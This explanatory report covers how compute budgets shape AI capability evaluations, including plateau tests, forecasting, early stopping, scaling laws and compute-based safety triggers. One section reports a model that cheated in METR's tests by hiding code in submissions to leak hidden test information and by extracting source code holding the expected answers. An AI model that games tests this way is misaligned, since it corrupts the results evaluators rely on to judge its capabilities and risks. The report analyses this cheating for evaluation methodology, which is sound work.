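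Suppose an agent achieves a 1.2% improvement for $1,000 and gains nothing from further spending. If each 1% costs $2,500 in human work, a person would need 1.2 × $2,500 = $3,000 for the same improvement, so the two curves cross there and the horizon is $3,000. The agent has saved $2,000, which METR considers a somewhat better guide to its economic value than the horizon, but harder to estimate. If people actually need $5,000 for each 1%, the horizon doubles to $6,000, although the agent is no better. METR acknowledges that its estimate of human costs could be far off, but expects comparisons between models to still hold if it is.

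The expenditure horizon has no finite value once an agent beats people at every budget, and it is unstable if the human and agent curves have similar slopes. METR notes that the ratio of human cost to agent cost at a fixed score still works when the agent is always ahead.

### Runs in which the model cheats

All of these figures are accurate only if the recorded successes are real. That condition was not met in METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which estimated the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, the measure that Kwa, West and colleagues proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

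METR (2026) counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task prohibited. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold.

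| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same model and the same runs. For comparison, when AISI increased the token budget twentyfold, the leading models' estimated horizon on cyber tasks grew about sevenfold.

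None of the three treatments is clearly right. A cheating run resembles a censored one, because nobody knows whether the model would have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a failure therefore tends to underestimate the model. Leaving it out assumes that the remaining runs are representative, and here it left no data for several informative long tasks. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models based partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend.

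Cheating can also change the shape of a capability curve. Suppose that the last two successes in the ten-run example, at six and eight million tokens, were cheating. If evaluators count them as successes, the curve rises to 50%. If they count them as failures, the curve stays flat at 30% from two million tokens onwards. If they exclude both runs, the curve is also flat from that point, but at 38% (three successes in eight runs). Evaluators should therefore review the transcripts of successes as well as failures, especially the late successes that determine whether the curve is still rising.

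## Judging whether the budget was large enough

A capability curve ends at the largest budget the evaluator tested. Whether more tokens would have added anything has to be judged from the last stretch of the curve. McFadyen and colleagues use the gain over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Dividing by log₁₀ 2, about 0.30, converts the gain into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers call growth weak if g is below 1. The ten runs in the earlier worked example scored 30% at five million tokens and 50% at ten million. Their g is 20 / 0.30, or about 66 points per tenfold increase, so the curve is still rising steeply.

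The same test would have been misleading at a smaller cap. If the evaluator had stopped those runs at five million tokens, g would have been zero, because no run succeeded during the last doubling, from 2.5 to 5 million. But the next two successes came at six and eight million.

Even large tests have this problem, because a threshold of 1 point per tenfold increase in budget allows a gain of only 0.30 points over the last doubling. Three of the study's benchmarks have 100 tasks, with five runs per task behind each curve. On those benchmarks, 0.30 points equals 1.5 of the 500 runs, so growth counts as weak if one run succeeds during the last doubling but not if two do. On FrontierMath, which has 60 runs per curve, one such success gives a g of 5.5.

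A g of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. If none of 60 independent runs succeeds during the last doubling, the true gain could still be about 5 points, or 16 points per tenfold increase. With 500 runs, this upper limit falls to about 2 points per tenfold increase. A bootstrap won't show this uncertainty, because resampling runs with no late successes always gives zero. McFadyen and colleagues present their threshold as a descriptive convention, and it is too sensitive to settle a safety decision.

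### Which benchmarks levelled off

| Benchmark | Cap (tokens) | Models still above the threshold at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks | 50M | All ten |
| TerminalBench | 10M | All six |
| The Last Ones | 100M | Three of five |
| FrontierMath | 10M | Mostly the later models |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30M | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 with and without feedback; Opus 4.5 only without; Opus 4.6 only with |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5M | Opus 4.6 without feedback; Opus 4 and 4.6 with it |
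| HealthBench | 10M | None of six |

The TerminalBench result is compatible with the average gain of only 1.3 points that the same study found there, because that gain came from raising the budget from 7.3 to 10 million tokens, less than half a doubling. This is about 9 points per tenfold increase, the unit used in the test. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain of 0.3 points from 16 to 30 million tokens is close to 1 point per tenfold increase, which probably explains why the models fall on both sides of the threshold there without a clear pattern.

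The log of how each run ended gives a firmer upper limit on what a higher cap could add. If the models don't know the cap, raising it changes only the runs that used up their budget. On TerminalBench with feedback, 65.8% of runs succeeded, 21.0% ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and 13.2% ran out of tokens. A higher cap alone could therefore add at most 13.2 points. The corresponding limits are 5.0 points on FrontierMath, 4.2 on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, averaged over the six models. If the scaffold can resume stopped runs, an evaluator can also save money by continuing only those that ran out of tokens.

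On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, the oldest and newest models both levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress at a low score, apparently because it lacked the skill to go further. Mythos Preview had already completed most of the 32 steps on average, and a run that finishes the whole attack can't score any higher. The test doesn't distinguish these cases, so a report needs to give the height of the curve as well as its slope. Listing the steps where runs got stuck also helps, because if every run stops at the same step, a missing skill is more likely than a short budget. With one task and five runs per model, though, any explanation of why these models levelled off is tentative.

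### Checking for a false plateau

A flat curve can also come from the rules of the run or from the way the evaluator calculated the score.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| A turn limit or timeout ended the runs | Count the runs that each limit stopped, then raise it for a sample |
| The agent gave up, or a repetition guard stopped it | Compare tokens used with tokens allowed; ask the agent to continue, or loosen the guard |
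| Summaries of the transcript lost information | See whether progress stops after a compaction; try another method |
| The agent could submit only once | Allow further submissions on a sample of tasks |
| The grader doesn't reward better answers | Have a stronger grader or an expert mark early and late answers |
| The remaining tasks are broken | Run a known correct solution through the grader |
| The average hides a group of tasks that still improves | Calculate g separately for the longest tasks |
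| One long run is a poor use of the budget | Split the same total among several runs |

The evaluator should do the first two checks first, because they can start from the existing logs and need new runs only if the logs point to a problem. The check on long tasks matters because a fixed budget affects them most. Suppose ten of 100 tasks are long and their success rate rises by two points in the last doubling of the budget, while the other 90 stay flat. The average rises by 0.2 points, which counts as weak growth, although the long tasks are improving by almost 7 points per tenfold increase.

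If a curve stays flat after all these checks, the evaluator can reasonably conclude that more tokens would add little under the protocols tried. A better scaffold might still change the result.

### Minimum informative budgets

Evaluators would save a lot of work if they knew in advance how large a budget each test needs. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model's reach (the share of tasks it can solve at all) stops rising as compute increases. The invented results below show why the choice of measure matters.

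| Budget | Reach | Success rate on reached tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| 10M | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 50M | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| 100M | 60% | 80% | 48% |

The score is still rising at the cap, by 20 points per tenfold increase in budget, so it fails the plateau test. But the model solved no new tasks beyond 50 million tokens, and the score rose after that only because the model solved the same tasks more reliably. Fifty million tokens would be enough to find out which tasks this model can do, but not how reliably it does them.

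In July 2026 AISI described this as work in progress. It gave no figure for any benchmark and no rule for how long reach has to stay flat. The evaluator in the example also had to pay for runs of 100 million tokens to learn that 50 million was enough. This saves money only if the result applies to other models or tests, and AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large budgets suggests that it often won't apply to the next generation. Developers' budgets can't replace a measured minimum either, because they usually reflect cost and convenience.

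The minimum budget should probably also depend on task length, because longer tasks tend to need more tokens. A single budget for a whole benchmark would then be wasteful on the short tasks or too small for the long ones.

### Forecasting expensive results from cheap runs

The alternative to paying for the largest budget is to predict its result. An evaluator with data up to 100 million tokens who wants a forecast for a billion could proceed like this:

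1. Fit a curve to the results up to 10 million tokens.
2. Predict the result at 100 million, which the fit has not used, and compare it with the measured one.
3. Refit the curve with all the data and forecast the result at a billion.
4. Give a prediction interval, the range in which the new measurement should fall with a stated probability.

The second step tests the forecast over the same tenfold distance that the third step covers. The forecast depends heavily on the type of curve, and METR describes two common ones. In log-linear scaling, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points to the score, while in a power law it multiplies the score by the same factor. If a model scores 5% at one million tokens and 10% at ten million, log-linear scaling predicts 20% at one billion and a power law predicts 40%.

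More data at low budgets doesn't necessarily help to choose between curves. Let x be the logarithm (base 10) of the budget in millions of tokens, and take these two invented curves:

A(x) = 20 + 10x

B(x) = 40 / (1 + 3^(−x))

| Budget | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1M | 10% | 10% |
| 1M | 20% | 20% |
| 10M | 30% | 30% |
| 100M | 40% | 36% |
| 1B | 50% | 39% |

Between 0.1 and 10 million tokens, curves A and B never differ by more than 0.4 percentage points, so no practical number of runs could tell them apart. The plateau test can't distinguish them either, because at 10 million tokens g is 10 for A and about 9 for B. But A reaches 50% by a billion tokens and is still rising, while B never exceeds 40%. The data up to 10 million tokens don't show where A would flatten, although it must do so eventually, since at this rate it would pass 100% at 10¹⁴ tokens.

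At 100 million tokens, the two curves differ by only four points, a gap that the choice of 100 tasks could easily hide. The prediction interval therefore has to include the disagreement between plausible curves as well as the sampling error. If resampling the tasks moves each forecast by five points either way, the range at a billion tokens is at least 34% to 55%. An interval from curve A alone would be 45% to 55%, which looks much more precise, but using it means assuming that curve A is right, which is the main question.

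There is little evidence on how well such forecasts perform. AISI lists forecasting from lower-budget runs as an open question and is developing methods for it. METR's staff wrongly expected RE-Bench scores to level off quickly with more attempts. A forecast could also have failed on The Last Ones. No model completed this range with less than 30 million tokens, so a curve fitted to completion rates at smaller budgets would have been based only on zeros. The number of steps completed would have been a better guide, because it rises before the first full success.

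*Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (Cerruti, May 2026) argues that safety evaluations should make projections of this kind, because a model that seems safe in a limited test may become unsafe when an attacker spends more on it. The paper assumes that attackers adapt and spend as much as is economically rational, for example by generating many variants of a prompt or using other models to improve an attack. This is a sensible way to choose the budget to forecast for, but it makes the forecast harder, because the curve from one fixed scaffold covers longer runs of the same attack, and a different method would have a different curve.

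### Gains beyond the compute used in training

A forecast may also fail at a point that outsiders can't see. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes gains within the range of compute per task used in a model's training from gains beyond it, which he calls "compute extrapolation". A model trained with at most 100,000 reasoning tokens per task may stop improving there, or it may still be improving at a million or a billion. Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 stopped, and that developers began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains.

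He sets the boundary at N, an amount of compute per task chosen so that tasks using N or less account for 99% of all training compute. He avoids using the maximum because a single outlier can determine it. If every training task used 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations except one that used 10²¹, that task would make the maximum ten thousand times higher, although the model can have learned little from it.

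Two quantities describe what happens beyond N. The *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The *slope* is the actual gain beyond N divided by the gain predicted by the curve fitted below N. Suppose a model scores 40% at N, and the curve predicts 50% at ten times N. If the model scores 46% there, it has gained six of the ten predicted points, so its slope is 0.6. Tillman expects the slope to usually fall as compute increases, and believes many methods have no absolute ceiling or an extremely high one.

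A forecaster needs to know N to interpret a curve that rises steadily to ten million tokens. If N is one million, the model has kept improving up to ten times beyond its training range, which is some evidence that it will continue. If N is 100 million, every measurement lies within the training range, so the data don't show how the model extrapolates, and a forecast for a billion tokens has to rely on them anyway. Curves A and B could easily come from the same model with two different values of N.

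Developers know how they distributed compute across training tasks, but outside evaluators usually don't. Tillman believes compute extrapolation makes dangerous-capability evaluations much harder. Past models are a poor guide if newer ones continue to improve where older ones stopped. If a developer disclosed even a rough value of N, an evaluator could at least see which part of a forecast has some support in the data. The distinction is less useful for methods that a model doesn't learn, such as voting among separate answers, because these have no training range to exceed.

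### Stopping repeated runs early

An evaluator can also free up compute for large budgets by making fewer runs. Evaluators usually run every task the same number of times, even after the result is clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduces optstop, an open-source AISI tool that stops repeating runs once the estimate is good enough. It works with Inspect, AISI's evaluation software.

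1. The evaluator divides the test into groups, such as one model on one benchmark at one token budget, and plans a maximum number of runs.
2. The runs start in random order. After each batch, optstop estimates the success rate on each task and the average for the group. The group estimate comes from a hierarchical Bayesian model, which combines information across tasks but lets their success rates differ.
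3. For each estimate, optstop calculates a 97% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 97% probability if the statistical model is right.
4. It stops sampling when the interval is narrower than a chosen width. A width of 5 percentage points means a precision of about ±2.5 points. Tasks and groups have separate targets.
5. It also stops if the interval has practically ceased to narrow. If neither rule applies, the group runs to its planned maximum.

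If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five as a safeguard before comparing it with the target, so a 5-point target becomes a 1-point target. This gives rare successes more time to appear.

Pilditch tested the optstop tool on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, each with about 200 tasks and ten runs per task. Pilditch completed every run while optstop recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping at those points would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs, with an average of 81%. The resulting scores differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. The average saving was higher for continuous scores (95%) than for pass-or-fail tests (73%), because a continuous score carries more information per run.

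Those savings come from short questions and writing tasks, so they may not carry over to agents that work for 50 million tokens. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that a test with fewer planned runs may save less, but that cutting even a few expensive runs can matter.

At its largest saving, the method stopped after 54 runs, so it never tried at least 146 of the 200 tasks. Skipping them hardly affects an average, but one of those tasks might have revealed a dangerous skill. The method can also miss rare successes. A model that succeeds in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of failing all of the first 100. The main experiment didn't test the safeguard against this because the lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch examined the safeguard separately.

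The stated precision can also be misleading. In a simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. And if the second stopping rule ended the sampling, the interval may be wider than the target. For independent pass-or-fail runs with a success rate near 50%, a precision of ±2.5 points requires about 1,900 runs. Every pass-or-fail test in the study stopped within about 820 runs, so the second rule probably ended the test with a success rate near 50%. The tool logs the reason for each stop, and evaluators should report it with the score. They also need to turn on Inspect's random ordering, which is off by default, because a batch of easy tasks at the start could otherwise bias the result.

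A precision of ±2.5 points is good enough for many comparisons of scores, but far too coarse for the plateau test, which depends on a gain of 0.30 points. An evaluator who wants both to compare scores and to test for a plateau should let the runs at the largest budget continue until the gain over the last doubling is precise enough. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues) makes a similar argument about sequential testing in general: ranking models, selecting one and checking progress during development need different amounts of data.

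AISI's *Early Stopping* documentation explains that Inspect's feature skips whole tasks or repeats, which reduces the number of runs but leaves each remaining run its full budget. Other methods with similar names shorten the run itself. *ESTAR* (2026), for example, uses a small classifier to detect when a model's reasoning has become redundant, so the system can cut it off and ask for an answer. That can make a product cheaper, but in a capability test it acts as another limit on compute. If the classifier is wrong about the hard tasks, it ends runs that would have succeeded later, and the curve flattens because of the classifier rather than the token cap.

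## Testing across training budgets

A capability curve usually shows how a finished model's performance changes with the compute it uses on each task. Evaluators can also vary the compute used to train the model, which developers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Results from small training budgets are most useful to a developer that is planning a larger model and has to prepare safeguards before it exists.

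### Families, checkpoints and fine-tuning

The cleanest comparison uses a *model family*, a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained and finished in the same way. The evaluator can give every member the same test at the same inference budgets and plot the scores against training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b are a small family that anyone can download. According to MIRI, the larger one took nine times as much compute to train. But two models aren't enough to show the shape of a curve, and few organisations apart from the large developers can afford to train half a dozen models just to test them. Outsiders can instead compare published models from several developers, but those models also differ in their data and methods, and the training compute of most closed models is only an estimate.

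A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Developers already save checkpoints in case a run crashes, so the only extra work is the testing, and a test can give a warning while there is still time to stop the run. But a checkpoint from a tenth of the way through is not equivalent to a finished model trained with a tenth of the compute. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of a run, which produces part of the late improvement. A checkpoint also lacks the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. To address this, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the company's rules for testing and safeguarding its models, committed the company to fine-tuning checkpoints before testing them. Only the developer has the checkpoints of a closed model, though some open projects publish theirs.

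*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. It shows what capabilities somebody could add with little further training, for instance after stealing the model. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic judged a model by what it could do after improvements costing less than 1% of its training cost. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, 1% of the compute is 10²³ FLOP, which is also the limit that MIRI's governance team has proposed for training added to a finished model. Fine-tuning can also stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, which evaluators could otherwise mistake for inability. It can't show what a model with ten times the original training would do. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can fine-tune it, but outsiders can fine-tune a closed model only through whatever service the developer offers.

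### Smooth error, uneven success

In *pre-training*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its average prediction error on text it has not seen is the *loss*. A *scaling law* is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of small models and use to predict the loss of a larger one. A common form is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and A and α are constants from the fit. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the rest of the loss by 10^(−α). With invented values of E = 0.6, α = 0.1 and a loss of 1.00 at 10²³ FLOP, the next three tenfold increases reduce the loss to 0.92, 0.85 and 0.80.

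Such a smooth decline doesn't guarantee a smooth rise in the number of tasks a model can do. For example, a hypothetical task might require 100 correct steps, where the chance of a mistake at each step halves with every tenfold increase in training compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chance of a mistake per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 8% | 0.02% |
| 10²³ | 4% | 1.7% |
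| 10²⁴ | 2% | 13% |
| 10²⁵ | 1% | 37% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.5% | 61% |

An evaluator who ran each of the two smallest models 500 times would expect no successes from one and about eight from the other, which is a poor basis for predicting a 61% success rate. Measuring the error per step would give a much better forecast, but most real tasks don't divide neatly into steps.

On multiple-choice tests, a larger model can have a lower loss on the right answer without scoring higher. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong answer 35%, while a larger model gives them 34% and 38%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer, but it still chooses the wrong one. Its score also depends on how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers, which the loss doesn't measure.

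The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023). OpenAI used models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's performance on a subset of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which tends to change more smoothly than the pass rate itself. OpenAI had a series of its own small models to work from, and it acknowledged that some other capabilities remained hard to predict.

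### What a training budget can reach

Outsiders rarely have such a series, but they do have thousands of published models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for about 5,000 models on six benchmarks and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. They matched each model with the estimated compute used to pre-train the base model it was built on. Models with the same compute can differ widely, because developers fine-tune them in different ways. The researchers therefore didn't fit an average. They estimated a *capability boundary*, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of training compute do not exceed:

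q(z) = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

Here z is the logarithm (base 10) of the training compute. The curve is S-shaped. It starts near y₀, can rise by at most H, and rises faster if b is larger. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary was at these scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56% |
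| MATH Lvl 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries last by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. If a boundary still holds, about 98% of the newer models should fall below it. On four benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of 98%. On MATH Lvl 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many newer models exceeded the old boundary.

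This evidence is useful, but it supports a narrower claim than OpenAI's forecast did. The researchers compared old and new models only within the range of compute that both groups covered, so the check doesn't show whether the curve holds for models larger than any in the data. Most of the periods were also just three months long. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve, so knowing the compute helped, but not enormously.

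Fine-tuning affects these curves a great deal. Zhang and colleagues often found that a base model with more training compute scored lower than one with less. The boundary for fine-tuned models rose much more consistently with compute. The gap between base and fine-tuned models was small on MMLU-Pro and large on mathematics and instruction-following, so testing models before fine-tuning would underestimate some skills far more than others.

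The boundary for mathematics also moved over time. In a separate fit based on model size, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Lvl 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The 54% figure for mathematics at 10²⁴ FLOP pools several periods, so it is probably already too low.

An evaluator repeating this kind of study doesn't have to test every model. Zhang and colleagues chose models across all levels of compute, favoring those that would reduce the curve's uncertainty the most for their cost. They recovered nearly the same boundaries with about 20% of the full testing cost, and with only 5% on GPQA and MUSR.

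### Exchanging training for inference

A developer can sometimes save training compute by letting the model work longer on each task. MIRI's estimate of this exchange comes from an analysis that Fernando Ruiloba Portilla wrote during a fellowship there. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached a score of 0.70 with 111,300 output tokens. Models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million:

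1,600,000 / 111,300 ≈ 14.4 ≈ 10^1.16

MIRI describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but its own token counts give a factor of about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both factors fall within the range in an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson, that using 10 to 100 times the inference compute makes up for training with a tenth of the compute.

The factor of 14 is rough. Each point in the comparison averages the ten best results for a range of training compute and a range of tokens, so the factor doesn't compare two individual models. The token counts cover the whole test, not a single question. MIRI warns that errors in the estimates of training compute are large enough to affect the ratio. The factor also overstates the extra computation needed at test time, because a model with less training compute is usually smaller and needs less computation per token. If the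 number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, a common rule of thumb, the larger model needs about 3.2 times as much computation per token. Generating 14 times as many tokens with the smaller model would then take only about 4.5 times as much computation.

An evaluator with two models from the same family can directly estimate the trade-off between training and inference compute by testing both models at two inference budgets. In this hypothetical example, the larger model was trained with ten times as much compute as the smaller one.

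| Test | Model | Success with 1M tokens | Success with 10M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Small | 40% | 50% |
| Easier | Large | 52% | 62% |
| Harder | Small | 5% | 7% |
| Harder | Large | 15% | 27% |

On the easier test, the small model gains 10 points from a tenfold increase in tokens and needs 12 more to match the large model's score at one million tokens. If it kept improving at that rate, it would need about 16 (10^1.2) times as many tokens to match that score. On the harder test, it gains 2 points from a tenfold increase and needs 10, so it would need 100,000 (10⁵) times as many tokens, and its curve would almost certainly flatten first. The large model's lead on the harder test also grows with the budget, from 10 points to 20.

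MIRI found differences of this kind between the two gpt-oss models. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as steeply with token count as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model's score rose more steeply. MIRI suggests that larger models generally benefit more on harder tests. It also writes that inference replaces training most effectively on hard, long tasks, but its results suggest the opposite, since a small model that gains little from extra tokens can't catch up by using more of them. Neither conclusion is secure, because the slopes are based on only two models and two effort settings.

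Extra tokens stop making up for less training once the smaller model's curve reaches its plateau. The plateau's position may depend on how much compute per task the model used in training, which is the boundary Tillman describes. Likewise, much more training helps a model little if it has almost no tokens to work with. MIRI's data cover single attempts, so they don't show how far a small model could get by making many attempts and selecting the best.

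This trade-off weakens any rule based only on training compute. MIRI's governance team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. On GPQA Diamond, a model at that limit could match one trained with ten times the compute if it used 14 times the tokens. A training threshold therefore limits capability to a given level only at a particular inference budget. It also becomes less strict over time where methods improve, as the results for mathematics show. MIRI still considers training thresholds useful because models with more training scored higher at every inference budget it examined. That is a good reason to keep measuring training compute, but a limit meant to prevent a particular capability would have to be lower than tests with small inference budgets suggest.

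### Perplexity as a shared measure

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers compare models by their prediction error rather than by the compute they used. If a model gives the tokens that actually occur in a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

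Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss in the scaling law, and lower values are better. For four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the natural logarithms add up to −4.61. Dividing by four and changing the sign gives a log-perplexity of 1.15. *Perplexity* itself is e^1.15, or about 3.2, which means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens.

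OpenAI measured its models on part of its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. The last two columns below are calculated from OpenAI's figures, assuming it used natural logarithms. The typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
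| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% |

The Microsoft figure comes from the company's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as quoted by the blogger thezvi. Suleyman puts MAI-2 Base at roughly the level of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

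Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit would come with a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not name a first limit or a date.

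Different tokenizers make such limits hard to share. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte text equally well, with a total error of 200. One tokenizer divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, so the models' log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the text in bytes and by ln 2. Both models then score 0.29. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's only because both models use the same tokenizer and Microsoft had permission to use the same test data. Even OpenAI's series may be inconsistent, as Thezvi reports a concern that it doesn't correct for the tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produces fewer tokens for the same text, each token is harder to predict, and the uncorrected figures would understate the progress since GPT-4.

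The choice of test data also affects the results, because a model trained on more code will probably do better on a test made of code, even if it is no better at anything else. *Paloma* (Magnusson and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that measures prediction error separately in 546 domains of English and code, because a good score in one doesn't guarantee a good score in another. Measuring domains separately under Pachocki's proposal would show whether a model had improved generally or only on one company's software. OpenAI acknowledges that developers use different evaluation datasets and training data, but expects them to find ways to compare their models if they agree to be transparent.

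The most serious objection is that perplexity misses progress made after pre-training. According to thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 differed little from GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In that time, reasoning models appeared and agents became able to use far larger budgets. A limit based on perplexity alone would have reflected almost none of this progress. OpenAI concedes the point, since written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

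OpenAI also acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which value. Thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the sudden progress in mathematics but doubts that it shows cause and effect, because perplexity and many other things were improving at the same time. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers point out that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

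OpenAI's last caveat is that nobody knows the lowest achievable value, the E in the scaling law. The amount of compute that a limit corresponds to depends on this value. With the invented α of 0.1, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about four times the training compute if E is 0.30, but about 110 times if E is 0.60.

For now, perplexity is most useful for tracking one developer's pre-training over time, using the same data and tokenizer. It can show that a new base model differs enough from the last one to need thorough testing.

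### Training compute as a trigger for new tests

Developers' policies have used similar measures. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, even during a training run, and every three months regardless of any increase. Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as more computation. If a developer triples its training compute and also makes training three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. Anthropic planned to track it through measures such as the loss on a test set, so prediction error helped determine when to test.

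Anthropic paired its fourfold interval with a safety margin, aiming to design tests that would give a warning while a model still had at least six times less effective compute than the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test could then quadruple its effective compute before the next and still be below that level. OpenAI chose a shorter interval, promising tests at every doubling of effective compute during training, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. During a hundredfold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's rule would require three tests and OpenAI's would require six.

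These rules proved hard to apply. The version history of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company completed one round of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not confidently predict one.

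Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the factor of four, but used it to decide which models needed full testing. A model needed full testing if it improved on automated tests by as much as expected from a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds had accumulated. Anthropic based the second condition on time because it had no measure of how much those improvements added.

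A testing trigger based on training can miss capability gains from larger inference budgets. If the trade-off in MIRI's data also holds for smaller steps, a fourfold increase in training compute improves performance on GPQA Diamond about as much as using five times as many tokens. A user can increase a finished model's token budget that much in a moment, without any new training that would trigger a test.

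Both companies now put more weight on assessing models and their risks directly. By 2025, OpenAI was producing Capabilities Reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around Risk Reports, which cover its models' capabilities, how they could cause harm and the safeguards in place. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, Anthropic says it can't specify far in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong case for safety instead.

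That version still uses effective compute to measure the speed of progress. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, and one sign of this would be that the rate of progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled rate means two years' growth in one, or a factor of 81.

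## Reporting the results and applying them to safety thresholds

AISI asks evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a model failed because it was weak or because the test stopped it too soon. McFadyen and colleagues also want evaluators to report results over a range of budgets and to justify each protocol rule by the use, or the attacker, that the test is meant to represent.

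### A minimum report

The table below is a minimum report for an invented model on an invented test of hacking tasks. The scores at 2 and 50 million tokens come from AISI's illustration of how much a result can change with the token budget.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
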